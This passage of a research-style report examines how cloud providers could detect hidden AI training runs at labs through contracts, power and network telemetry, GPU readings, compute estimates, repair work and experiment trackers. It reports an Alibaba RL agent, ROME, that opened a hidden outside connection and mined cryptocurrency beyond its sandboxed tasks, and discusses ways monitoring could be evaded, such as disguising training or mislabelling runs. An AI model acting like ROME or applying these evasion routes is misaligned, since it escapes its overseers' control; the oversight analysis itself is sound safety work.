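In 2024 Microsoft often knew more about OpenAI's work than its contract rights required OpenAI to share. Semafor reported that Microsoft saw OpenAI's products long before release, because the companies worked together to prepare them for many users. Mustafa Suleyman, then the new head of Microsoft's AI division, could study the algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. This irritated some people at OpenAI, because Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the rival that OpenAI's founders had set out to counter.

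A few months later, in autumn 2024, Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff during a video call to explain how o1 worked, according to The Information's *Microsoft's AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI*. OpenAI had just introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in a chain of thought before it answers. Suleyman was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation on how it had built this ability into the model. The account came from one person who was present for the conversation and two other Microsoft employees who had heard about it.

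The New York Times reported similar friction in October 2024. *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability*, a shortened version of the article by Metz, Isaac and Griffith (2024), draws on interviews with 19 people familiar with the relationship. A passage quoted in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI* describes Suleyman yelling at an OpenAI employee on a video call because he thought OpenAI was delivering new technology too slowly. This may have been the same call, but the passage does not mention o1.

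OpenAI may not have owed Microsoft the documentation. If Microsoft's rights covered launched products but not secret research, the companies could reasonably have disagreed about o1, a launched product that depended on a new and closely guarded method. The definition of research IP they announced a year later seems to cover such a method. Neither company has said whether the dispute led to that wording.

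The o1 dispute suggests that a secret project would be hard to find through contract rights. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and knew that o1 existed, but a senior Microsoft executive who asked specific questions still had trouble getting answers. With a hidden model, Microsoft would not even know what to ask for. If it did ask about something unusual, a refusal to explain would not be very suspicious, because labs have good commercial reasons to keep their methods from a competitor.

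OpenAI staff also complained, according to the passage Thurrott quoted, that Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI software without following the procedures the companies had agreed on. This suggests that some Microsoft employees could technically access more than OpenAI had formally handed over. Such an employee might accidentally find traces of an undisclosed project, but people hiding the project from their own colleagues would have good reason to keep its code out of any shared system.

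### How far rights differ between partnerships

Amazon and Google do not necessarily have the same position at Anthropic that Microsoft has at OpenAI. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether all three relationships counted as mergers under British law. FTC staff noted that the CMA invited comments on Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, and opened investigations into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in August 2024 and Google's in October.

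An important test in these cases is "material influence", the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises. An investor has material influence if it can significantly affect a company's policy, even without a majority of the shares. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained effective control. In November 2024 it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. It closed the Amazon case in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the deal to qualify for review, so it did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had.

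These decisions are only a rough guide to what an investor knows about a lab, because an investor could receive detailed weekly reports without having any power over the company, or have a say in major decisions and learn very little about daily research. The decisions also predate the much larger deals of 2026. Still, the CMA reached different results for Microsoft and Google after examining each relationship, which is a good reason not to treat Microsoft's rights as the industry standard.

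### Whether a lab must disclose each training run

No published clause requires an AI lab to tell its cloud provider about every training run. Advance notice applies only to important decisions, and parity applies only to models that the lab sells. Microsoft's research rights, if they survive, cover OpenAI's methods and internal models, but no published clause requires OpenAI to report them.

The October 2025 agreement included limits on computing power, but they applied to Microsoft's models. The limits would take effect if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. OpenAI described them as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. Somebody would presumably have to check how much computing power Microsoft had used, but the companies did not explain how. The agreement's expert panel would have examined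 OpenAI's work only after OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI.

An unpublished contract clause could require a lab to give its cloud provider a list of its training runs. Companies black out parts of the contracts they publish, as Anthropic did with the capacity milestones in its agreement with Amazon, and the FTC's staff could not reveal everything they read. But a lab would have strong reasons to resist such a clause. A large lab may run many experiments at once, and the company receiving the list would often be a competitor. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a separate run, for example whether a job becomes a new run when engineers stop it, change a setting and restart it from saved weights.

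If a provider did negotiate such a clause, the lab's own staff would write the list, and the people behind a secret project would leave it off or describe it as something routine. The list could still help a provider that had its own records of machine use. If 10,000 accelerators had been busy for three weeks and nothing on the list accounted for them, the provider could ask the lab what they had been running. It would have to be careful about whom it asked, because its usual contact might be one of the people hiding the project.

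## What the hardware shows the company that runs it

A cloud provider has to monitor the equipment that powers the chips, cools them and carries data between them. These measurements can show that a large job is running, and sometimes what type of job it is, even if the lab doesn't tell the provider.

Heim and colleagues looked into which of these records providers already keep. They read the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, and held six interviews with commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024. Providers keep billing records, and they measure power consumption and the traffic between machines for maintenance. Some also collect readings from inside each machine, such as how busy the accelerators are. Providers don't normally collect a customer's code, data or training settings.

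According to the interviews, providers often use the measurements to understand customers' workloads so they can run their services more efficiently. Some providers therefore had a commercial reason to study what their customers were running before anyone asked them to do it for oversight. The interviews are nearly three years old, though, and don't show how any provider treats a customer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic.

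### Power and cooling

The operator of a data centre can measure how much electricity each building and rack of machines draws. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system gives a slower reading of the same total. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster whose engineers limited each GPU to 1,020 watts. At roughly one kilowatt per accelerator, the 10,000-accelerator job in the earlier example would draw about 10 megawatts, not counting the rest of the equipment.

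Training also makes the power draw rise and fall in a regular pattern. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that each accelerator draws close to its maximum power while it calculates, and that its draw can fall almost to the idle level when it stops to exchange results. All the accelerators do this at the same time, so their swings add up.

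The power draw of an Nvidia H100 falls by about 80 per cent within milliseconds when this happens, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a power supply that absorbs such swings. If all the accelerators in the 10-megawatt job did the same, its draw would drop to about 2 megawatts and then jump back. In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Power also dips, less often, when the job pauses to save a checkpoint, a copy of its progress that lets engineers restart after a failure.

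The largest jobs can make power draw swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts, which is visible in individual racks, across the data centre and on the electricity grid. These swings can damage generators if their rhythm matches a frequency at which the equipment naturally vibrates. A provider therefore can't ignore a very large training run, even if it has no interest in what the customer is training. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes an on-call engineer watching the power trace while colleagues message each other asking "Is this your job?" The scene is a joke rather than a reported incident, but it shows how staff might notice a job before they know whose it is.

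Serving users doesn't create similar electrical patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). A strong, regular swing in power use is therefore good evidence of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often such a method would raise false alarms. An AI lab is unlikely to rent a cluster for climate simulation, so that confusion matters less for labs. A more common problem would be a cluster running dozens of training jobs at once, because their swings would overlap in the building-wide reading. The operator would need readings from individual racks to separate them.

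Providers are also removing the swings in power draw. Choukse and colleagues tested a program that gives idle accelerators throwaway calculations, and a chip setting that keeps power above a minimum. They also simulated batteries inside the racks. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* describes a cluster where smoothing software completely removed the training pulses. With the *EasyRider* power supply, a drop that takes milliseconds inside the rack reaches the grid gradually, over 30 seconds or more. A power company may therefore lose the best sign of a training run, although it would still see the total draw.

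The operator may get more detailed data as a result. Oracle's smoother runs on the same accelerators as the training job and checks every few milliseconds whether each one is busy, because it has to fill the gaps without slowing the job. Choukse and colleagues also propose monitoring power patterns continuously across the whole data centre. If the smoothing failed and a dangerous rhythm appeared, the system would slow the machines or, in the worst case, disconnect some of them. Such a system would have to detect large training jobs to work.

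Power companies give the operator another reason to know about big jobs in advance. They compare a site's planned and actual consumption every 5 to 15 minutes, and may fine an operator that uses much more or less than planned. But a lab could satisfy the operator by telling it what load to expect and on what day, without explaining what the job was for.

### Traffic through the network switches

Network switches pass data between machines. The operator can record when each transfer began, which machines were involved, how much data they exchanged and how long it took, without reading the data.

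*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) showed how much an operator can work out from these records. The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, wanted to help maintenance staff find out why training jobs were slow. The staff knew which machines each customer had rented, but not how many jobs the customer was running or which machines each job used.

Their software starts with each accelerator in its own group and merges the groups of any two accelerators that exchange data. If A sends data to B and B sends data to C, the software places all three in the same job, even if A and C never communicate directly. Accelerators inside one machine can exchange data without using a switch, so one job may at first appear as several groups. The software then uses the operator's map of the cluster to merge groups that occupy exactly the same machines.

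The software then works out how the customer has divided the job. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different data and combine their results at the end of each step. In pipeline parallelism, different machines hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results from one to the next. The software can distinguish the two because pipeline transfers are small and uniform, while data-parallel transfers come in large bursts of differently sized pieces. These bursts mark the end of each step, so the software can also use them to reconstruct a timeline of the whole job.

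In a test on an internal cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the researchers identified 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic and confirmed the result with the people running the jobs. In five other jobs, each on 1,024 GPUs, the software correctly identified the type of every connection, again from one minute of data. The reconstructed timeline of another 1,024-GPU job was within 0.3 per cent of the job's own records.

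These results show that an operator can often see where one job ends and the next begins, even when the customer has rented the whole cluster and doesn't say how it is used. The operator could then count the steps in a job, which would be about 180,000 for a three-week run with one step every ten seconds. The operator couldn't tell from the count what the model was learning, since the records don't include the contents of the transfers.

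Jiang and colleagues couldn't see how outside customers had set up their jobs, so they checked their results only against internal users' jobs, all of which were training jobs. Serving a model too large for one machine also requires accelerators to exchange data, and the tests don't show how reliably traffic alone would distinguish training from serving. The test clusters were also much smaller than those used for frontier training.

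Huawei Cloud has used the software on a working platform since October 2024. Jiang and colleagues say that most operators of such platforms already monitor their switches but make little use of the data. A provider may therefore already have the data it needs to list a lab's jobs, even if it has never done so.

The operator can also measure traffic that enters or leaves the cluster. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to exchange little data with the internet, whereas a model that serves users has to receive requests and send answers. Heavy traffic between two clusters might mean that a single job spans both.

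### Readings from individual machines

A data centre with many thousands of accelerators always has some that are overheating or failing, so operators watch the condition of each machine. Nvidia's chips come with a monitoring tool that reports basic readings such as temperature and power draw. The tool doesn't noticeably slow the job or reveal code, data or weights.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether these readings are enough to recognise training. The researchers recorded nine readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. The readings covered how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in and out of the chip. Some runs trained models, some used existing models to answer questions or label images, and others did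 unrelated work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency.

The researchers then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories. It classified 30-second stretches of readings as training or other work and was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It identified about 99 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work.

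Training is recognisable partly because it takes more computation. To answer a question, a model only has to pass the text forwards through its layers. During training, it must also work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as just processing it, and uses more energy.

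An error rate of 3 per cent can still produce many false alarms. A day contains 2,880 half-minute stretches, so the classifier would wrongly flag an accelerator that serves users all day about 88 times. The provider could ignore isolated flags and react only when many accelerators showed the same result for hours. This would remove scattered errors, but not those caused by an unusual kind of work that consistently resembles training.

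Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training as other work. The classifier was right about 92 per cent of the time on average when the type of disguise was missing from its training data, but only 43 to 87 per cent for the hardest types. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect than training on one.

Earlier evidence was weaker. Heim and colleagues reported that in 2022 Weiss and colleagues had told apart AI workloads that used ten different model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would carry over to a commercial data centre, because researchers in this field had mostly run the workloads themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought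 that classifying workloads from measurements such as power was "likely difficult" if a well-resourced government was trying to hide them, but more feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code.

Rahman and Tajdari's results are more encouraging, but their largest test machines had eight GPUs. They also ran all the workloads themselves, which was one reason Heim and colleagues had doubted the earlier results. Their classifier did well with several GPUs, so a training run on 20,000 accelerators might well be easier to recognise than one on eight, but they didn't test anything close to that size.

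Even a perfect classifier would be of limited use for finding a secret project at an AI lab. OpenAI, for example, uses so much of its computing power for research that a provider searching for training would find it everywhere, and nearly all of it would be approved. The classifier would be more useful if the lab had promised to use a particular cluster only for serving customers. Training on that cluster would then break the promise, and the provider could ask the lab about it specifically.

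### Storage and the job scheduler

A large training run regularly saves checkpoints to storage. If the provider runs the storage system, it can see when a large file arrives and how big it is, even if encryption hides the contents. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. A checkpoint usually also contains other data needed to resume training, so its size gives a rough upper limit on the size of the model.

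Storage traffic could also be a sign that somebody was retraining an existing model, which is the cheaper way to create a secret loyalty. The job would begin by reading a very large file and later save files of a similar size. But a job restarted after a crash does the same, and ordinary fine-tuning also starts from saved weights. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Rahman and Tajdari used storage traffic in their tests, so it's hard to say how much it would add to the other measurements.

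The job scheduler, a program that decides which job runs on which machines and when, would be a much more direct source than power or network data. The scheduler's records typically show when each job started and stopped, how many machines it used and which account submitted it. They might also include a project name, though it could be as uninformative as "test-14". But many large customers run the scheduler themselves, so the provider doesn't have these records.

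### Virtual machines, bare metal and managed services

How much a provider sees inside the machines depends on which software the provider runs. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on part or all of a physical one. The provider controls the hypervisor, the software underneath the virtual machine that divides up the hardware and keeps customers apart. Bare metal has no hypervisor, and the customer is responsible for all the software on the machine. In a managed service, the customer hands over its code and data, and the provider's software starts and runs the job.

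Heim and colleagues point out that the provider keeps control of the network in all three cases, even when it rents out bare metal. It can also measure the power the machines draw, unless another company runs the building and keeps the readings. Choosing bare metal therefore doesn't hide a large job's existence or rough size. The three cases differ mainly in how much the provider can see of accelerator readings and records of individual jobs.

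| How the lab rents | Power and network traffic | Detailed accelerator readings | Records of individual jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Available | Sometimes available; the customer's software often controls the accelerators directly | The provider sees virtual machines start and stop, but not the jobs inside them |
| Bare metal | Available | Difficult to collect without the customer's help | The provider must infer jobs from power and traffic |
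| Managed service | Available | Usually available | The provider's own software starts the jobs |

The provider may see less inside a virtual machine than its control of the hypervisor suggests. Choukse and colleagues note that most large providers give the customer's virtual machine direct access to the GPUs because this is faster. They say this makes their power-smoothing program harder to run, since the program would need close cooperation between the customer and the provider. It could also make detailed readings harder to collect.

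Rahman and Tajdari assumed that a cloud customer controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the operating system and the hardware. A lab that rents bare metal also controls the operating system, so it could switch off the readings or alter them before they reached the provider. Some hardware has a separate management channel that doesn't pass through the customer's operating system. Choukse and colleagues describe one that lets a provider adjust the power settings of newer Nvidia chips. Depending on the machine, such a channel may or may not supply all nine readings that the classifier needs.

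Managed services also vary in how much they show the provider. Jiang and colleagues name Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI as platforms where customers can rent machines for training while keeping the details of their jobs private. A provider that runs more of the software generally sees more, but it can't necessarily see every job's settings just because the product is described as "managed".

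### Estimating how much computation a job used

A provider can estimate the size of a training run from four numbers:

C = N × t × P × u

C is the total number of operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). N is the number of accelerators, t is the time in seconds, P is the most operations one accelerator can perform per second, and u is the share of that maximum that the job achieves.

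Suppose a lab uses 20,000 accelerators for 60 days, which is 5,184,000 seconds. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second at most, and the job achieves 40 per cent of that:

C = 20,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^25 operations

The provider knows some of these numbers much better than others.

| Input | What the provider knows | What it may have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| N, accelerators | How many the customer rents | How many worked on this particular job |
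| t, time | How long the customer had them | When this job started, paused and stopped |
| P, peak speed | The chip's published maximum | Which number format the job used, since chips work faster with less precise numbers |
| u, share of peak used | Sometimes an estimate from machine readings | Usually the exact value |

A guess of 30 per cent for u gives a total of about 3.1 × 10^25, and a guess of 50 per cent gives about 5.2 × 10^25. Power readings can narrow the range, but Heim and colleagues point out that power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider would have to calibrate the readings for each type of chip. A reading that shows the chip is busy isn't enough either because, as Oracle explains, a GPU can look active and still draw very different amounts of power depending on what it is running.

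If the provider knows nothing about how the lab used the machines, it can set u to 100 per cent and treat the result as a ceiling, which in this example is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The ceiling is just over that threshold, while the provider's best estimate is well below it. From rental records alone, the provider could therefore tell that the lab could have carried out a reportable run, but not whether it did.

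The ceiling also covers everything the lab did with those machines, not just one run. To assign the total to a single job, the provider would need something like the network records that Jiang and colleagues used.

With the same values for P and u, the three-week job on 10,000 accelerators comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations. A provider with good network data could probably detect a job of this size and estimate its total operations to within a factor of two. Retraining an existing model might take far fewer and would be easier to miss among a lab's ordinary experiments.

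### A firewall alert at Alibaba

In one case, a cloud provider's equipment detected a problem in a training run before the people running it did. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team trained ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. ROME was supposed to work inside a sandbox, an environment with limited access to other systems.

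Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from servers used to train a model. Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team training the model first assumed that the servers were misconfigured or that an outsider had broken in, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several runs.

The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their own training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer and used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Neither was part of its tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026)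 reported that Alibaba and the research team did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the team's paper remains the main account.

The firewall detected activity that didn't show up in the team's training charts, without reading the model's weights or the training data. But the researchers couldn't tell from the alerts what was causing the traffic. They worked that out from their own logs, which an outside provider wouldn't normally have. They also wanted to find the cause. A team hiding the activity could have told the provider that it was a configuration error, which is what the researchers had first suspected.

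The agent was also unusually easy to notice because it broke network rules. A secret training run would not have to contact unfamiliar computers or probe anyone's internal network. It could run on machines the lab had properly rented and read data from the lab's usual storage, which would not trigger a firewall alert.

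## What engineers learn by building and repairing clusters together

Automatic measurements can show that a training run has slowed or stopped, but often not why. An engineer has to find the fault, and may need to ask the lab what its job was doing at the time. Some of the provider's engineers also help design chips and clusters for a lab's future models, and a few may work inside the lab itself. Engineers in these roles can learn things that billing records and power measurements don't show.

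### Why labs need the provider's engineers

AI accelerators break far more often than ordinary server parts. Dong, Qian and colleagues, who run training clusters at Alibaba Cloud, report in *Evolution of Aegis* (2025) that an Nvidia H100 fails after about 200 days of operation on average, and the older A100 after about 400. They counted between 100 and 230 critical failures a week in one cluster with roughly 10,000 GPUs. GPUs caused a little under half of Alibaba's failures. The rest came from parts such as processors, memory, network cards and optical cables.

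A single failure can stop the whole job, because the accelerators wait for one another at every step. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 405B model. These wasted more than 2.12 million GPU-hours, worth over $18 million at Microsoft Azure prices, according to *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). After each interruption, somebody has to find the cause, take the faulty machine out of the job and reload the last checkpoint. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that this can take from several hours to days. A lab that rents its machines can restart the job itself, but its staff can't normally enter the data centre to replace a cable.

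The software breaks too, partly because it keeps changing. New chips arrive with drivers, compilers and communication software that their makers are still improving. Alibaba Cloud installs urgent updates every week and others every month, and Dong and colleagues say these updates still trigger many failures.

### A fault at Azure, from report to repair

Yang and colleagues, from two universities and Microsoft Research, studied about 1,300 incidents on Azure's GPU clusters between April 2023 and March 2024. Both Microsoft teams and outside customers used the clusters. Half of the incidents took longer than 52.5 hours to bring under control. In one, a user's job failed with the error "invalid device ordinal", which usually means a program has tried to use a GPU the machine can't detect.

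An incident starts when the user or Azure's monitoring system detects a problem. At this stage the provider knows which machines are affected and who rents them, but little about the job. In this case the user also reported an error code from the GPU's driver and a drop in processor use and network traffic.

Some users send full logs and instructions for reproducing a fault. Others send only a stack trace, the list of functions a program was running when it failed. Even a stack trace can be revealing, because it may contain names the lab's programmers chose. A function called "compute_reward", for example, would suggest reinforcement learning.

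The ticketing system then sends the report to the right team, and an on-call engineer investigates. The engineer typically runs standard tests of the GPUs' connections, reads the error logs and checks the hardware's fault counters. These tests run the provider's programs instead of the customer's, so they show the condition of the machines and nothing about the model.

Rebooting the machine cleared the error, but it came back when training resumed. The driver software in the user's container image, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run, didn't match the version on the virtual machine. The GPU was fine. To find the mismatch, the engineers had to learn which software the user had packaged with the job, but they didn't need to know what the model was learning. Yang and colleagues say that providers can't see the settings of a customer's job.

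If the hardware had been at fault, the job would have moved to another machine. At Alibaba Cloud, engineers reboot the faulty machine and run a series of stress tests on it. If it passes, they return it to service. If it fails, they send it for repair, which can take weeks or months. They also send a machine for repair if it passes three times but keeps causing failures. The repair technicians don't need to know whose job it was running.

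### Finding faults without the customer's code

Alibaba Cloud built the diagnosis system Aegis because its customers would not let it inspect their code. ByteDance, which trains its own models, can place monitors inside the training program. Dong and colleagues considered such monitoring impractical for a public cloud provider. They could have asked customers to sign new agreements allowing it, but expected most to refuse.

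The first version of Aegis went into service in September 2023. It combined logs from machines and network switches with the training job's own log. If a machine reported an error that was certain to stop a job, Aegis removed that machine and restarted the job. If connection errors appeared on only one or two machines, it removed those machines without working out which was faulty. When the errors were more widespread, it looked for a machine common to the broken connections, then checked the network and its settings.

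If all of this failed, Alibaba took every machine in the job out of service and tried to reproduce the fault. It couldn't run the customer's model, so it tried a range of typical models until one failed in the same way. The engineers may learn a little about the customer's model from a match, since the two presumably compute and exchange data in similar ways, but many different models share these patterns.

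Taking every machine out of service was expensive, so Alibaba changed its approach in the second version, deployed in June 2024. The accelerators in a training job exchange results through a collective communication library, a separate piece of software that the provider can replace without touching the customer's code. Alibaba's version of the library keeps three counts for each GPU and each type of exchange:

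- how many exchanges the GPU has started
- how many individual transfers it has requested
- how many of those transfers have finished

Suppose every GPU except one has started its 501st exchange, and the remaining GPU has started only 500. That GPU got stuck while calculating, and the others are waiting for it. If every GPU has started the 501st exchange but one has unfinished transfers, the problem is in the network or in a GPU at either end of those transfers.

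Aegis can also find a GPU that is merely slow. The slowest GPU arrives last at each exchange and so spends the least time waiting for the others. If a GPU's exchanges take less than 80 per cent of the average time, Aegis identifies it as the cause of the delay.

The first version of Aegis, Alibaba's system for diagnosing failures, cut the time that GPUs sat idle during diagnosis by 71 per cent in the following month. The second version cut the remaining idle time by 91 per cent. It also raised the share of failures that Aegis could diagnose without taking the whole job offline from 77 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Alibaba also began testing machines before handing them over, because 73 per cent of failed jobs had failed in their first ten minutes. These tests found faults in 1 to 2 per cent of machines and, together with later improvements, reduced restarts by about 84 per cent.

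All these results come from an Alibaba team training the company's own language model, because customers' figures are confidential. They don't show how well Aegis works for outside labs, whose software and models vary more. But Aegis had served dozens of large clusters for over a year when Dong and colleagues published, so a provider can evidently keep customers' training running without reading their code.

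In rare cases, none of the typical models reproduced the fault, and Alibaba's engineers had to work closely with the customer to recreate it and collect more information. A provider's repair staff probably learn the most about a lab's work from such cases, because ordinary diagnosis has failed and the customer badly wants help.

### When customers let the provider see more

Confidential code makes some problems very slow to solve. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that before Alibaba Cloud had better tools, its engineers spent days to months trying to reproduce slow training jobs with similar open-source models, and could not reproduce 7.4 per cent of the problems.

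EROICA is a tool that customers can add to their training program with one line of code. It measures how long each training step takes. If the steps slow by more than 5 per cent, it records what every accelerator is doing for about 20 seconds. It then reduces roughly 3 gigabytes of data per accelerator to a 30-kilobyte summary and sends that to a central program. Most of the summary consists of function names and the chains of functions that called them.

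Alibaba used EROICA for a year and a half on clusters totaling about 100,000 GPUs. The tool found the cause of 78 of the 80 serious slowdowns that earlier methods could not explain. Inefficient customer code was the most common cause. In one case, a job on 3,072 GPUs took 5 seconds per step instead of the expected 3.5, partly because data was arriving too slowly from storage. The engineers knew that this job was training a text-to-video model. Someone trying to speed up a job will often learn what type of model it is training, even without receiving the code.

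An operator that controls the machines could collect more. *SysOM-AI* (Zheng, Mao et al., 2026) describes a system that continuously records which functions are running on more than 80,000 GPUs at Alibaba, down to the line number in Python code, and links them to a job identifier. It collects about 400 terabytes a day. Engineers used it to diagnose 94 problems in six months, and the typical diagnosis time fell from days to about ten minutes. The system shows that this kind of monitoring is technically possible, but because it covers Alibaba's own fleet, it doesn't show whether an outside lab would accept it.

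| System | What the user has to do | What the operator receives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Run the job with Alibaba's version of the communication library | Counts and timings of data exchanges, plus machine and training logs | Dong and colleagues |
| EROICA | Add one line to the training program | Function names and hardware use during a slowdown | Guan and colleagues |
| SysOM-AI | Change one setting outside the training program | A continuous record of functions, linked to job identifiers | Zheng and colleagues |

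Function names don't come close to fully describing a model. They may show that a job uses reinforcement learning, but not whose interests the model is being trained to serve. People running a secret project could also reuse the lab's standard training code and change only the data, so the names would look the same as in any other job.

### A compiler bug on Google's chips

Google makes the TPU chip and its compiler, the program that turns a lab's code into instructions for the chip. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic changed how its Claude models choose each token (a word or piece of a word), which exposed a bug in Google's compiler. A fast method for finding the most likely next tokens sometimes gave the wrong result, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025).

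Two other faults overlapped with this one, and Anthropic was running Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. According to Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), the problem also affected the older Claude Opus 3. Anthropic undid the change, worked with Google's compiler team on a fix and switched to an exact method of choosing tokens. It published a full account on September 17.

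Engineers fixing a compiler usually want a short program that triggers the bug. Such a program could show Google how Anthropic carries out one step of text generation, without including any weights or training data. The bug in this case affected models that were already answering users. Fixing a similar bug in a training run could require the same cooperation, but engineers could do it without learning what the run was for.

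Google also sells access to Claude through its own cloud platform, but the bug did not affect Claude there or on other companies' platforms. Google would have had trouble noticing it from its own service, so it depended on Anthropic to describe it.

### Designing clusters and chips for a lab

Engineers who design a cluster for an AI lab need to know about models the lab hasn't built yet. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use. The FTC staff report quotes Microsoft's statement that the machine was "designed specifically to train that company's AI models". Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers, and later described it as a joint effort by OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft's own engineers and researchers.

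A team designing such a machine would want to know roughly how large the models would be, how the lab planned to divide them between accelerators, and how much data the accelerators would exchange. Microsoft's designers may therefore have known a good deal about OpenAI's largest planned training runs. Their view was unusually complete because Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. A designer at one of OpenAI's many suppliers today would see less of its plans.

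OpenAI later also helped refine Microsoft's Maia chip and tested it with its own models, according to Sam Altman. Anthropic is similarly working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design group, to develop future generations of Trainium. Chip designers want to know which calculations take up most of a model's time and how much memory it needs, and the lab is the best source for both.

Providers have strong commercial reasons to seek this help. In at least one of the partnerships that FTC staff studied, a participant estimated that joint design had given the provider's chips better performance for their price. At least one provider also wanted to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips.

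What engineers learn by building and repairing clusters together is more useful for predicting a lab's next generation of models than for finding a hidden training run. A chip takes years to design, so its designers plan for broad types of model. A few people secretly retraining an existing model would use chips that were already installed and would have no reason to talk to the designers.

### Engineers who work inside the other company

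At least one partnership in the FTC study allowed the companies to exchange employees, who could join the partner's teams, develop products with them and spend most of their working time there. One company described such employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. Much of what makes training succeed is practical experience that engineers may never write down, so working with a team can teach someone more than reading its documents.

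Engineers can also move from the lab to the provider, and they may teach it just as much. Another company document expressed interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on training models, improving fine-tuning, making models answer faster and researching new model designs. The document doesn't show that this happened, but the work it lists covers almost every stage of a model's development.

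Labs also met their providers regularly to "resolve issues that [were] blocking" their work. FTC staff noted that an ordinary customer might have to pay extra for this level of support. A meeting about a blocked training run would probably reveal that the run existed, how urgent it was and what had gone wrong. The provider's engineers might hear about an unreleased model this way months before the public.

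Like a board observer, an embedded engineer sees roughly what their colleagues see, and would probably miss a project hidden from those colleagues. The engineer might still notice indirect signs, such as machines that are supposed to be free but are always busy. Somebody who knew the team's plans would learn more from these signs than an on-call engineer reading a ticket would.

### When a provider owns the experiment tracker

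Researchers use experiment-tracking software to record and compare their training runs. A record typically includes the run's name, who started it, its settings and charts of how well the model is learning. Network traffic can show that a run is happening, but the tracker may contain the lab's own description of its purpose.

CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, bought the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases in 2025. In *W&B being acquired by CoreWeave*, published that March, Weights & Biases said it had supported nearly all of the teams building large language models at developers such as OpenAI, Meta and Cohere. It did not say how much of their work those teams recorded with its software.

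Both companies promised that Weights & Biases would keep working with other providers' services. When CoreWeave completed the purchase in May, it said customers could choose "any deployment option, any infrastructure provider" and any model or software framework. But in that statement and the two that Weights & Biases published in March and May, neither company promised to keep customers' training records separate from CoreWeave's cloud business. Individual customers' contracts may well contain such a promise.

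CoreWeave also said the purchase gave it "actionable insight into AI's highest-impact uses across the industry". This could just mean that it would learn which products customers wanted, and it isn't evidence that CoreWeave staff read anyone's training records. A lab can reduce the risk by running the tracking software on its own servers, as long as the software doesn't send the records elsewhere.

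A provider with access to both the tracker and the machines could compare the tracker's records with the jobs run on the machines. It could do the same with a list of training runs supplied under a contract. Some large jobs would have no record for innocent reasons, such as a team using different tracking software, and a secret project could be recorded under an ordinary name.

### Who learns most, and where the knowledge goes

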